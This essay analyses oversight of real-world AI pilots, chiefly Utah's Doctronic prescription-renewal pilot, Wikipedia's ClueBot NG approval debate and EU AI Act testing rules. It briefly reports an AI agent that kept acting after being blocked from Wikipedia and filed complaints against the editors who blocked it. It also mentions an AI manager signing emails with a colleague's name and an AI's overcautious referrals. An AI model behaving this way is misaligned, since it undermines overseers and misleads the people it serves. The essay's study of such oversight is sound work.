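Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and allowed it to temporarily suspend state rules for companies that want to test an AI product. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which was signed in October 2025 though titled a draft, sets the terms for Doctronic. The state's licensing division agreed not to treat prescription renewals by Doctronic's AI as unlicensed practice. It also relaxed parts of the telehealth law, including the requirement that the AI keep medical records and make them available to patients.

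Under another waiver, the division will not discipline doctors solely for being named as the prescriber on the AI's renewals without dealing with the patient. Without this promise, few doctors would agree to be named in the pilot. But doctors read prescriptions before signing them partly because they fear losing their licence, and the waiver weakens that reason just as the AI takes over more of the work.

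The agreement does not change patients' legal rights. Anyone the system harms can still sue Doctronic, which must cover any claims against the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Federal law and all privacy law still apply. Doctronic's website terms, however, asserted that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office objected to both clauses in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, about five months after patients began using the service. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a later presentation to the state's medical board, lists clearer liability terms among the improvements to the pilot.

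Doctronic also has a malpractice policy for its AI. Michelle Mello, a health law professor, pointed out in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not yet decided who is liable when such a system injures someone. Utah could not settle that question by contract, but it could have read the website terms before any patient accepted them.

### What the AI may renew, and when a doctor steps in

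The system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug or change a treatment plan. It covers about 190 drugs, including contraceptives and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. The list excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics.

According to the May memorandum, the list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. However, in the same memorandum, the office proposed requiring laboratory tests for patients on four drugs that were on the list. Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a recent blood test, and patients on three drugs that prevent blood clots would need current laboratory results.

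Before the AI discusses a prescription, Doctronic must give the patient its name and contact details, disclose that the patient is dealing with generative AI, explain how it will use their data and tell them how to complain to the state. The patient must acknowledge these disclosures. Patients also consent to take part and can ask for a doctor's review at any point. These terms are better than those given to Anna's job applicants, because a patient who refuses the AI can still get a decision.

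The patient then proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or label. The system checks the photograph against a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent health changes. If it approves the renewal, the pharmacist learns that an AI issued it and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

The system must automatically refer some cases to a doctor, such as when the pharmacy database shows a newer prescription with a different dose. Ordinary software can enforce that rule by comparing two records, even if the AI has misunderstood the patient. Doctronic also promises a referral when "clinical complexity" exceeds a preset level, but this rule can fail if the AI doesn't recognise that a case is complex. Operators should therefore keep as many thresholds as possible outside the AI, as the handbook that Luna forgot in San Francisco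 also shows.

### The first 250 patients

The signed agreement for the pilot requires doctors to review prescriptions for the first 250 patients in total. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a medical journal commentary, also gives 250 patients. *Utah becomes first state to pilot AI for prescription renewals*, an anonymous web article, incorrectly gives the requirement as the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, an error that has been widely repeated.

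The agreement sorts the drugs into at least nine classes, so a rule of 250 per class would have required at least 2,250 reviews before any class was released. The actual rule averages little more than one patient per drug, though common blood pressure pills will have many and some drugs may have none.

In the first phase, a Utah-licensed doctor reviews each of the AI's decisions before the pharmacy receives a prescription. In the second phase, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and doctors review all of them afterwards. In the third, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. This is a form of staged autonomy, which gives an AI more independence only after it has met a set standard under supervision.

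The agreement names several benchmarks for the first phase, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no passing threshold for any of them. Another benchmark, the percentage of requests the AI approves, measures how useful the service is more than how safe it is. In April, the state assured the medical board that the system would have to show "consistent safety" before the second phase. Without a figure, though, the state and Doctronic would have to decide what counts as consistent after seeing the results.

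### What 250 clean cases can show

If doctors review 250 cases and find no serious errors, the AI might be extremely reliable, or it might make a serious error in 1 of every 200 cases on average and, by chance, have made none in the cases reviewed.

If the true rate of serious errors is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the highest p at which a run with no errors would still happen at least 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This shortcut is called the rule of three, and it gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate.

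For 250 clean cases, the bound is 3/250, or 1.2%. At that rate, 100,000 renewals would include 1,200 serious errors. The real rate could be far lower, but 250 clean cases don't rule out a rate this high, and anyone who approves the next phase on that evidence accepts the possibility.

It takes about 3,000 cases without a serious error to bring the upper bound on the serious error rate below 0.1%, which would still allow up to 100 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. Doctronic's first two phases together cover 1,250 patients. If none of those cases had a serious error, the bound would be 0.24%, or 240 serious errors per 100,000 renewals.

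Reviewing 3,000 cases before release would be affordable. At five minutes each, the extra 2,750 reviews would take about 230 hours of doctors' time. Doctronic could also have tested the system on several thousand old refill requests, with no patient waiting for the answer, and had doctors judge the results. Before launch, it instead offered evidence from 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its treatment plans matched the doctors' 99.2% of the time. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

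The rule of three also assumes that cases are independent and that they resemble the cases that follow. A real pilot can easily break both assumptions. Several renewals for the same patient are not independent, which is a good reason to count patients, as Utah does. If only ten of the 250 patients took drugs that prevent clots, ten clean cases would leave an upper bound of about 26% for that group. (The rule of three gives 30% because it is less accurate for small numbers.) A good overall record built mostly on allergy tablets and blood pressure pills is therefore weak evidence about the drugs that worry doctors most.

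The system must also stay the same while clean cases are being counted. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests where it had been too cautious. That may well improve the system, but the clean cases from before the change are evidence about the old version. An operator should decide in advance which changes reset the count to zero.

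Finally, someone has to notice the errors, and in the third phase doctors would review only 5–10% of renewals. If the AI made 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals, that sample would include about 60 to 120 of them. That is plenty to reveal a high error rate and protect later patients, but doctors would never see most of the bad renewals.

Sample size also matters in the second phase. Fierce Healthcare reports that doctors will check only 10% of cases, but the agreement requires them to check all 1,000 patients. The outlet may have confused the two later phases, or the office may have changed the plan, which its director can do in writing. If doctors found no serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate would be 0.3% after a full review and 3% after a 10% sample.

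### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. When it recommended renewal, the reviewing doctor agreed 91% of the time and otherwise wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. When it referred a case, the doctor thought the referral was appropriate 69% of the time and overly cautious 31%. Out of every 100 requests, doctors questioned six or seven renewal recommendations and considered about nine referrals overly cautious.

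The state office welcomed the caution, writing in its data sheet that reducing overcaution would eventually improve access but "we aren't rushing to see that happen" (quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*). It is safer for a new system to err towards referral, because an unnecessary referral takes a few minutes of a doctor's time and delays the patient, while an unsafe renewal can put someone in hospital.

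A second doctor reviewed the approvals that the first had questioned, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two agreed with the AI. This figure is weaker than it looks because the second doctor saw only the disputed cases, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. If second doctors had also reviewed the undisputed approvals, they would probably have questioned some of them. The state replies that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other, which suggests that much of the disagreement was normal between doctors.

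The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they worked from the information the AI had collected. A reviewer can notice that the AI did not ask about bleeding, but not that the patient would have mentioned it to someone who listened more patiently. In June, the American College of Physicians warned that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor or, at most, moderate. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately tricking the system, but the state thought ordinary users were unlikely to be harmed. It did not yet have solid evidence of benefits.

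The lack of incidents is good news, but it mostly reflects the doctors' checks. Doctors approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the record covers only the AI and a doctor working together. In the next phase, doctors will no longer check renewals while there is still time to prevent harm. Doctronic is also required to report only the harms "of which Participant becomes aware", and a patient who goes to an emergency department with internal bleeding may not think to tell Doctronic.

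### The doctors nobody consulted

In its proposal to the state, Doctronic described the pilot as a chance for the medical board to learn and promised to share its benchmark results with the board. The board found out about the pilot after it had started. In a letter of 20 April, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately.

They argued that a refill is a medical decision because the doctor has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether side effects have appeared and whether the patient takes anything new that could interact with the drug. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a patient's situation has often changed after six months. Smith was especially concerned about blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Automatic renewal also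 removes the prompt to come in for a check-up when a prescription runs out.

The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory and that it should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting. Their point about current safety was sound, but the board was mainly worried about the later phases, and their response gave no figure the AI would have to reach before those phases began.

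The state has a better argument than that letter suggests. Many refills already get little attention. Doctors covering for colleagues approve long queues of requests, and Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without contacting the prescriber. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The May memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicines is associated with around 125,000 American deaths a year. The AI cannot prevent most of those deaths, but a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting weeks for an appointment is also at risk. Requiring full access to medical records, as some critics wanted, would have held the AI to a standard that many human prescribers don't meet.

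The state office acknowledged that this comparison has limits, since a pharmacist can talk to the patient and may remember them, and an emergency doctor can examine them. It also accepted that past records matter most in long-term illness, which is all the pilot covers. Its compromise was to make Doctronic recommend that patients share their medical records or have a free video appointment, and to record why patients declined both.

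Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, which promotes laws to license medical AI, attributes most of the opposition to doctors' fears about their income. Doctors do have a financial interest in keeping work that only they may do, and Doctronic has a financial interest too, but neither affects whether Smith's point about ulcers is true.

The criticism improved the pilot, but the state could have made almost all of the changes in November 2025, before the AI renewed any prescriptions. The May memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and the state later reported removing one drug from the list. The office also proposed that, before each refill, the AI ask patients on blood thinners about bleeding, possible symptoms of a brain bleed, newly started drugs that interact with the medicine, and recent or planned invasive procedures. Any positive answer would send the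 case to a doctor. The journal commentary in March had criticized the lack of a planned independent evaluation, and the state has since started one. It also set up a joint working group with the board.

Federal regulators have mostly not intervened. Doctronic's executives would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer whether they had sought permission from the FDA, which has not authorised any AI chatbot. If the agency treated the software as an unapproved medical device, its rules on human research could apply to the pilot.

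### Later pilots with numbers attached

Utah's later agreements are more precise. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, must reach fixed agreement rates, according to a Utah Department of Commerce fact sheet. In October 2026, the state authorised Nolla Health's AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out the company's conditions for moving between stages.

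| Pilot | A doctor checks before release | A doctor checks afterwards | Later checks | Required to move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic (about 190 drugs) | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | Benchmarks with no figures |
| Legion (psychiatric drugs) | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% |
| Nolla (acne) | First 100 patients, by two doctors | Up to 500 patients | 10% a month | 95% agreement, no serious adverse events and written state approval |

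Doctronic's first-reviewer agreement of 91% would have failed both Nolla's and Legion's tests. Its 97% figure, which counts agreement by either of two doctors, would have passed Nolla's test and failed Legion's. The pilots cover different drugs and may count agreement differently, so this doesn't prove that Doctronic's system is worse. But the definition of agreement can decide whether a system passes, so an operator that sets a 95% pass mark and waits for the results before deciding whose agreement counts has not really set its threshold in advance.

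Legion's first test allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests. An AI with a true disagreement rate of 1% would pass about 89% of the time, and one with a rate of 4% only about 3% of the time. The test is therefore a reasonably good filter if the company takes it only once. An AI with a true rate exactly at the 2% limit has about a 44% chance of passing, which rises to 69% if the company can try again with another 250 requests. The rules should therefore also specify what happens after a failure.

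In an agreement rate, a disagreement over a vitamin counts as much as one over a blood thinner. Nolla's condition of no serious adverse events helps with this, because a single such event blocks the next stage however good the average is. Meeting the condition doesn't show that such events are rare, since the upper bound on their rate is still 3% after 100 patients without one.

The programme has grown quickly. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) lists three new pilots in October, including one that draws up care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Two large Utah health systems have also joined (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). The state announced outside evaluators at the same time (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Doctronic was still in its first phase seven months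 after the announcement, although it had told reporters in July that it expected to fully automate refills soon. Its original 12 months ended in late October 2026, and the agreement allows one extension of up to a year.

### Checking the results every month

Doctronic sends the state a report each month. Frequent checks catch problems sooner, but they also make it more likely that a safe system will look dangerous by chance.

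Suppose the state tests at each check whether the results are significantly worse than the agreed standard, using the usual 5% level. A system that exactly meets the standard then has a 5% chance of a false alarm at a single check. With evenly spaced checks on the accumulated data, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14% for five checks and about 19% for ten. Five checks on separate batches of data would give 23%, but here each check includes the earlier cases, so the results tend to agree.

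Medical researchers have a standard correction for this, called a Pocock boundary. It uses the same stricter significance level at every check to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. For five checks, that level is about 1.6%.

The correction makes the test stricter, so it misses more real problems. In a check of 250 cases with an agreed limit of 2% disagreement, an AI exactly at the limit would be expected to produce five disagreements. The alarm goes off at ten disagreements when tested at the 5% level, and at 11 when tested at the corrected 1.6% level. If the AI's true disagreement rate is 4%, twice the limit, the uncorrected test detects the problem 54% of the time and the corrected test 42%.

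Pocock's correction makes sense when researchers are looking for a benefit, since a false positive could put a useless drug on the market for years. The consequences are different when the alarm concerns harm. In Utah, a false alarm would return doctors to approving each renewal for a few weeks while someone investigates, whereas a missed alarm would let patients keep receiving bad renewals. An operator can reasonably accept a 14% chance of an unnecessary pause, as long as it says so beforehand and plans for mistaken pauses, because people may otherwise start to ignore alarms after two false ones.

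Different actions can have different thresholds. A significant result on the uncorrected 5% test could bring doctors back to check each case, while one on the stricter test could suspend the pilot. In medical trials, an independent monitoring committee often reviews such results partway through.

### A clinician who watches live

Google took a more cautious approach when it tested AMIE, its medical conversation system, with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In their 2026 study, 100 patients described their symptoms to AMIE by text before an urgent-care appointment. A clinician watched every conversation live and could stop it if it met criteria set in advance. AMIE did not prescribe anything, but it suggested possible diagnoses, which the patient then discussed with a doctor.

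The clinicians did not have to stop any of the 100 conversations. By the rule of three, the true rate at which conversations need stopping could still be as high as 3%, so the study is much stronger evidence for a larger supervised trial than for removing the supervisor.

In Utah's first phase, a Doctronic doctor reads a finished case and can block a bad prescription, but is not there if a patient types something alarming halfway through. AMIE's supervisor watched the conversation live and could respond to such a message, but only to what was visible at the time. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual one in 90% of cases. A supervisor could not have known it was missing in the other 10%, because the researchers established the final diagnosis from medical records weeks later. Patients relied on the appointment that followed to catch those errors.

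Having a clinician watch every conversation saves no clinical time, and saving that time is the main reason to want the AI. Live supervision is sensible for the first hundred patients but impossible for 100,000 renewals. Doctronic could have used it for a few dozen patients at the start, before moving to the review of finished cases.

### A shop with three employees

Thresholds based on rates work when there are many similar cases. The recruitment experiment in the Philippines could have used one, because about 7% of Anna's calls broke down and a few hundred calls would have revealed this. In a shop with three employees, a rate is nearly useless. One unfair dismissal is a rate of 33%, and by then an employee has already been harmed. Even if the AI has treated all three fairly, the 95% upper bound on its rate of unfair treatment is about 63%. The shop could run for years without collecting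 enough cases to be confident about how its AI manager treats people.

In such a shop, a single event has to be enough to trigger intervention. A proposed dismissal should stop the process until a person outside the experiment has read the full record and heard from the employee. A breach of employment law, such as an unlawful rota, should suspend the AI's control over that task until someone has found the cause and paid any wages owed. If the AI makes a false statement to staff about their pay, hours or warnings, a person should correct it the same day and check what else the AI has told them.

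Event thresholds will sometimes interrupt an AI manager's correct decision. An independent reviewer would probably have upheld Luna's case against the worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. But a shop this small might see one proposed dismissal a year, so reviewing every one takes little time, whereas a doctor can't give the same attention to every renewal of a common blood pressure tablet.

Whoever sets the thresholds also has to choose the events in advance, and will miss some. Few people would have thought to write a rule about an AI signing emails with a colleague's name. A general threshold can cover some of the missed events by bringing in a person whenever an employee objects to one of the AI's decisions, without requiring the employee to prove that the decision was wrong.

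Simple software that the AI manager cannot change is enough to enforce most of these thresholds. A payroll system can block the removal of an employee until a named person approves it, and a rota program can reject a seventh consecutive working day. False statements are harder to detect automatically, but a person can read everything the AI sends to three employees.

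## Wikipedia's bot approvals: review by the people the system will judge

Utah's medical board learned about the AI prescriber only after the system was in use. On Wikipedia, volunteer editors can question the developers of a proposed bot and watch a trial of it before anyone approves it. These bots are automated accounts that edit without a person checking each change. In November 2010, editors used this process to challenge ClueBot NG, which undoes edits it classifies as vandalism. Less than eight hours after one editor argued on the approval page that its error rate was too high, a developer made the bot more cautious.

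### How a bot gets permission

As of May 2024, Wikipedia's bot policy requires approval for each task a bot performs. The operator files a public request describing exactly what the bot will do, and other editors can ask questions and object. The bot must have its own account, with a name that makes clear it is automated. Its operator must be identifiable and must repair any damage the bot causes.

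A member of the Bot Approvals Group, whose volunteers have experience programming and running bots, then usually grants a short trial. In *Bot policy/Archive 23* (2008), an archive of Wikipedia's bot policy talk page, an editor put the typical length at 50 or 100 edits. The editor was replying to someone who had found one morning that a faulty bot had made nearly 1,000 edits in two hours. Capping the number of edits limits such damage even when nobody is watching the bot.

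After the trial, the group can approve the bot, extend the trial or decline the request. It can decline, for example, because the operator has not shown that the community wants the task done. The group can also approve simple, uncontroversial tasks without a trial.

The policy generally forbids unsupervised bots from making changes that need human judgement, including spelling corrections, because nobody can foresee all the mistakes. It allows exceptions, such as removing vandalism "with a community-accepted false positive rate". A false positive is a good edit that the bot mistakes for vandalism. Utah's agreement with Doctronic contained no such accepted error rate.

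Many bots have a stop button. ClueBot NG's Wikipedia page, *User:ClueBot NG*, has one for administrators, who are experienced volunteers with extra powers. The page also has instructions for other editors on reporting a malfunction. Any administrator can block a bot that operates outside its approval. Editors can also ask for an approved bot to be re-examined, which can lead to new conditions or the loss of its approval.

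Wikipedia once opened its bot approvals group to anyone who had relevant experience and understood the policy. *BAG, CU nominations* (2008), an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, recounts that an editor had tried to abolish the group in May 2007 as a self-enforcing bureaucracy. Open membership ended the following February, after a self-nominated member hurriedly approved a bot that broke the policy. Candidates now go through a week of public discussion before they can join.

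### What editors objected to

ClueBot NG's developers estimated that its predecessor caught about 5% of vandalism. The new bot used a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to score each edit. It undid any edit that scored above a threshold and warned the contributor. A lower threshold would catch more vandalism but also remove more good edits.

For a paper published in MIS Quarterly in January 2026, Nadine Ostern, Jason Thatcher and three colleagues analysed weeks of public debate about the approval among editors, developers and Wikipedia leaders. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss*, they found that contributors' objections led the developers to refine the bot's rules, limit its authority and create formal ways to challenge it. Thatcher called this a "bot-human-bot negotiation", because contributors could not change the bot themselves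 but could appeal to people who could. Public debates are good evidence of how objections reached the developers, but much weaker evidence about contributors who never joined in.

Part of the debate survives on Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), and much of it concerned one number. The developers had first accepted a false positive rate of 0.5% and soon halved it to 0.25%, or one good edit in 400. At that setting, they said, the bot caught over half of all vandalism. (The university's account gives about 70%, which probably belongs to a less cautious setting.)

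On 28 November, an editor called Stepheng3 calculated that the bot's error rate of 0.25% on good edits, which sounds negligible, could mean that about 1 in 28 of its reverts was a mistake. If 10% of edits are vandalism and the bot catches 60% of them, then in 1,000 edits it would correctly undo 60 and wrongly undo about 2.25 of the 900 good ones. At 2,500 reverts a day, about 90 people a day would lose a good edit.

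Stepheng3 added that most of the wrongly reverted editors were newcomers with fewer than ten edits, who were unlikely to come back after a bot removed their work within seconds. Crispy1989, one of the developers, objected that nobody had shown these newcomers all left. That was true, but the worry was still reasonable. By 2010, automated tools already accounted for 40% of rejected contributions from newcomers, although the quality of newcomers' edits had stayed almost constant.

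An unregistered contributor whose edit the bot had wrongly removed wrote on the same page that the warning was harsh and did not make clear that the contributor could restore the edit. Reporting the mistake looked so daunting that the contributor gave up. Crispy1989 explained that an earlier vandalism warning had helped cause the mistake and had also triggered the harsher message. The developers had not found a way to tell innocent users how to restore an edit without also telling vandals.

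Other objections came with a proposed fix. The bot once undid an editor's removal of vandalism, putting the words "DONKEY BALLS" back into an article. Another editor, Peter Karlsen, suggested that the bot should score its own change before making it, as it would a stranger's edit. Karlsen also proposed building the neural network into Huggle, a program that shows suspicious edits to a person who decides whether to undo them. Crispy1989 thought this would help little, since the bot was meant to deal with vandalism before people had to.

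### What changed, and what it cost

Karlsen, who had already suggested a false positive rate of 0.1%, argued that nobody would object to a lower one. Crispy1989 answered that there was no consensus among editors for going below 0.25%. About two hours later, early on 29 November, Crispy1989 raised the score threshold anyway. With the new threshold, the bot made no mistakes on a test set of 963 good edits, and Crispy1989 estimated the rate at about 0.1%.

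The estimate was a reasonable guess from very little data. By the rule of three, no errors in 963 cases gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.31% on the error rate. Raising the threshold could only reduce the number of good edits removed, but this test couldn't show that the number had fallen by more than half.

If the rate did fall to 0.1%, the number of good edits lost each day would have fallen from 90 to about 36. The share of the bot's reverts that were wrong is harder to estimate, because the bot was now also catching less vandalism. Crispy1989 said it was still more than five times as effective as its predecessor, which implies a catch rate of over 25%. At 25%, about 1 revert in 29 would be wrong, almost the same as before, and at 40%, about 1 in 45. Karlsen had warned that fewer mistakes overall might not make each revert more reliable. Crispy1989 replied that further checks after the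 neural network had scored an edit stopped some of the mistakes, and pointed to a user who had to look through more than 100 reverts to find one error.

More caution also meant that readers saw more vandalism and volunteers had to remove more of it by hand. Researchers later calculated that the median time to undo a bad edit nearly doubled when ClueBot NG was offline.

The critics did not persuade Crispy1989, the developer, who complained of making these changes partly because the arguments took so much time. Crispy1989 counted only two people who strongly objected to the error rate and many who were happy with it. By this account, a couple of persistent editors got a setting changed by wearing down a volunteer. Open review does favour people with time to argue. But Stepheng3's arithmetic was correct regardless of how many people agreed with it, and the approvals group could still have chosen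 a different rate.

A rule already limited the bot's authority by preventing it from reverting the same person on the same article more than once a day. Anyone it had wrongly reverted could therefore restore the edit immediately, without waiting for someone to review an appeal, although this was of little use to people who did not know about the rule. Crispy1989 acknowledged that the rule let a fair amount of repeated vandalism through but would not weaken it without a significant community discussion.

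The formal appeals worked less well for the person appealing. Reports of mistakes went to a website where volunteers classified the disputed edits, and the developers used the results to train the bot. The reports helped prevent future mistakes, but the contributors who made them got no individual reply. Karlsen pointed out that the volunteers who run Wikipedia's edit filter, which can block a bad edit before it appears, answered every such report. The three people running ClueBot NG said they didn't have time to do this, and one of them was studying while working two jobs. On 1 December, Crispy1989 announced that the scattered explanations were now gathered into a few pages, including a list of common questions about false positives. The stricter 2024 policy requires the operator of any bot to answer questions and complaints promptly and civilly.

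### Were these the people the bot would judge?

Unlike the University of Zurich's ethics committee, Wikipedia's approvals group can refuse a project, and its members belong to the community that the project will affect. A good statistician on an expert committee could have calculated the 1 in 28, but it took someone who had tried to report a mistake and given up to point out that the process was too hard for a new user. The developer answered that complaint the same day.

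But the approval process was less democratic than it looks. Crispy1989 argued that only agreement within the approvals group counted, because other editors often lacked the knowledge to judge a bot. Karlsen thought approval needed a wider consensus, which is closer to the current policy. The group's members also have more in common with a bot's developers than with newcomers, since under the policy they should have written and run bots themselves.

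Newcomers had made most of the good edits that the bot wrongly removed, but they were largely missing from the debate, and experienced editors spoke for them. Few newcomers would know that an approval page existed. Even established editors tend to join late. An old discussion on Wikipedia's talk page for bot approval requests, *Bots/Requests for approval/Archive 5*, includes the complaint that few of them take part before approval and most objections come afterwards. The developers could have written to 50 people whose edits the bot had wrongly removed and asked what happened next.

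Some objections came only after the bot had begun to affect people. During the trial, ClueBot NG was already undoing real edits by contributors who had not agreed to take part. Karlsen asked why it could not continue with a dry run, only recording what it would have done. Crispy1989 answered that reviewing the results would take 100 times as long as answering reports of mistakes, since only about 1% of reverts were wrong, and that nobody would volunteer to classify edits for an inactive bot. The point about volunteers is a good one, but the developers would not have needed to review every result. A random sample of about 500 proposed reverts would have contained around five mistakes if the true error rate was 1%, and around 18 if it was 1 in 28.

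The process also depends on operators asking for permission. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* recounts how an autonomous AI agent edited Wikipedia in 2026, was blocked, and then filed a conduct complaint against human editors. The complaint made work for volunteers even though editors had blocked the agent.

### Staff and patients

Wikipedia's editors could object easily, partly because they are volunteers. They can leave without losing income, and Wikipedia needs them, which gives their objections some influence. A shop assistant who objects to an AI manager may depend on the job for income, so a lack of complaints from staff during a trial is poor evidence that they accept the system.

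Wikipedia's contributors argue in public, usually under pseudonyms. But in a shop with three employees, the operator will know who complained. A patient may not want to discuss a prescription in front of strangers. An operator can still publish what the AI is allowed to do, its error figures and a summary of the objections. A union or works council could also raise complaints without naming the employees who made them.

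The largest difference is that Wikipedia keeps the old version of every page, so a bot can act first and anyone can undo its edit in seconds. An AI manager could issue next month's rota in the same way, if staff can correct it before anyone has arranged childcare. It could not handle a dismissal this way, because a worker who wins an appeal six weeks later has still spent six weeks without wages. Likewise, an apology to a patient who ran out of blood pressure tablets after a wrongful refusal doesn't replace the missed doses. In these cases, the person has to keep the job or the medicine until someone has heard the appeal.

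Operators can copy the order of events more easily. Before opening Andon Market, Andon Labs could have shown a few experienced shop workers Luna's handbook and powers, and published its answers to their objections. For the first month, Luna could have drafted schedules for a person to issue, and the staff could have marked the mistakes. Utah could have published the list of drugs and asked patients and doctors which ones worried them. The medical board's warning about blood thinners could then have come before the first renewal.

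An appeals process also needs to be designed before launch. ClueBot NG's critics identified most of what it needs. The message announcing a decision should explain how to challenge it, in words that a new employee or a worried patient will understand. Someone with the power to change the outcome should reply by a fixed date. Until then, the disputed decision should not count against the person in later decisions, the way the earlier warning counted against the contributor who gave up.

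Even a good appeals process will miss many mistakes, because some people never appeal. ClueBot NG's developers were right to calculate its error rate from random edits that people had checked by hand, rather than from complaints. An operator testing an AI manager can do the same by having someone review a random sample of its decisions, including those nobody objected to.

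## The European Union's rules for testing AI in real-world conditions

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets rules for testing AI systems that can affect people's jobs, health or rights. A company can test such a system on real people before selling it or putting it into service, provided that a public authority approves the plan and the people concerned consent. These rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. The café that Andon Labs runs in Stockholm under an AI manager may well fall outside them, although it looks like an obvious case for them.

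### Which systems and which tests

The Act places its heaviest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Many of these are listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses such as recruitment and managing workers. Others are products, or safety parts of products, that already need outside checks under older EU laws, such as many medical devices. Article 60 originally allowed real-world testing only for the uses in Annex III. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", extended it to medical devices and other products in Section A of Annex I. An AI prescriber like Doctronic's could therefore be tested under Article 60 if it counted as a high-risk medical device, though it would also have to follow any existing rules on testing devices.

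The AI Act exempts most research and development until a system reaches the market or goes into service. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a version of the Act with the changes marked, shows that this exemption does not cover real-world testing. A company can test an AI manager's dismissal decisions on simulated employees without approval, but it needs approval to test them on real ones.

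Article 60 covers only tests run before the provider, the organisation that develops the system, puts it on the market or into service. Once an AI interviewer is on sale, an employer would not need an Article 60 testing plan to randomly assign applicants to it, as PSG did in the Philippines.

### From a plan to an approved test

The provider first writes a plan describing the test's objectives, methods, location, participants, duration, monitoring and organisation. It sends the plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, in the country where the test will take place. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved. However, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, which reproduces the amended text, the provider must wait for authorisation if the country's law does not provide for approval by silence.

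Approval by silence has a reasonable purpose, because an understaffed office could otherwise hold up a harmless test for a year. Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish business federation, asked for quick permits, arguing that time to market is often decisive for competitiveness. But approval by silence gives a plan that nobody has read the same legal standing as one that experts have examined. An understaffed authority could at least start with the plans in which an AI can end someone's employment.

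It is also unclear what a plan must contain. Article 60 requires the Commission, the EU's executive, to specify the details in separate rules, but the Commission does not appear to have adopted any by December 2026. MLex's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* lists the Commission's priorities for the year as general-purpose AI models, regulatory sandboxes and the supervisory role of its AI Office. The Act's definition of a plan mentions monitoring but not thresholds for intervention, so a plan could provide for monitoring dismissals without stating what would end the test. The Commission could fix this by requiring each plan to list the events and error rates at which people will step in.

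The provider must also register the test in an EU database. Annex IX requires the entry to include an identification number, contact details, a description of the system, a summary of the plan and any later suspension. Under Article 71 of the Act, only the Commission and the authorities can read the entry unless the provider agrees to make it public. A barista in such a test would receive its identification number but might not be able to read the entry.

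A provider from outside the EU, such as Andon Labs, needs an establishment or a legal representative in the EU. It can send test data out of the EU only with the safeguards that EU law requires. If another organisation will use the system during the test, the two must agree in writing on who is responsible for what.

A test may last only as long as its objectives require, up to six months. The provider can extend it by another six months without new approval if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. Much shorter tests would miss weaknesses that take months to appear, such as Luna forgetting the handbook in San Francisco.

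### Safeguards during the test

People with suitable qualifications, training and authority must oversee the test. Someone who can watch the AI but not overrule it would not meet this condition.

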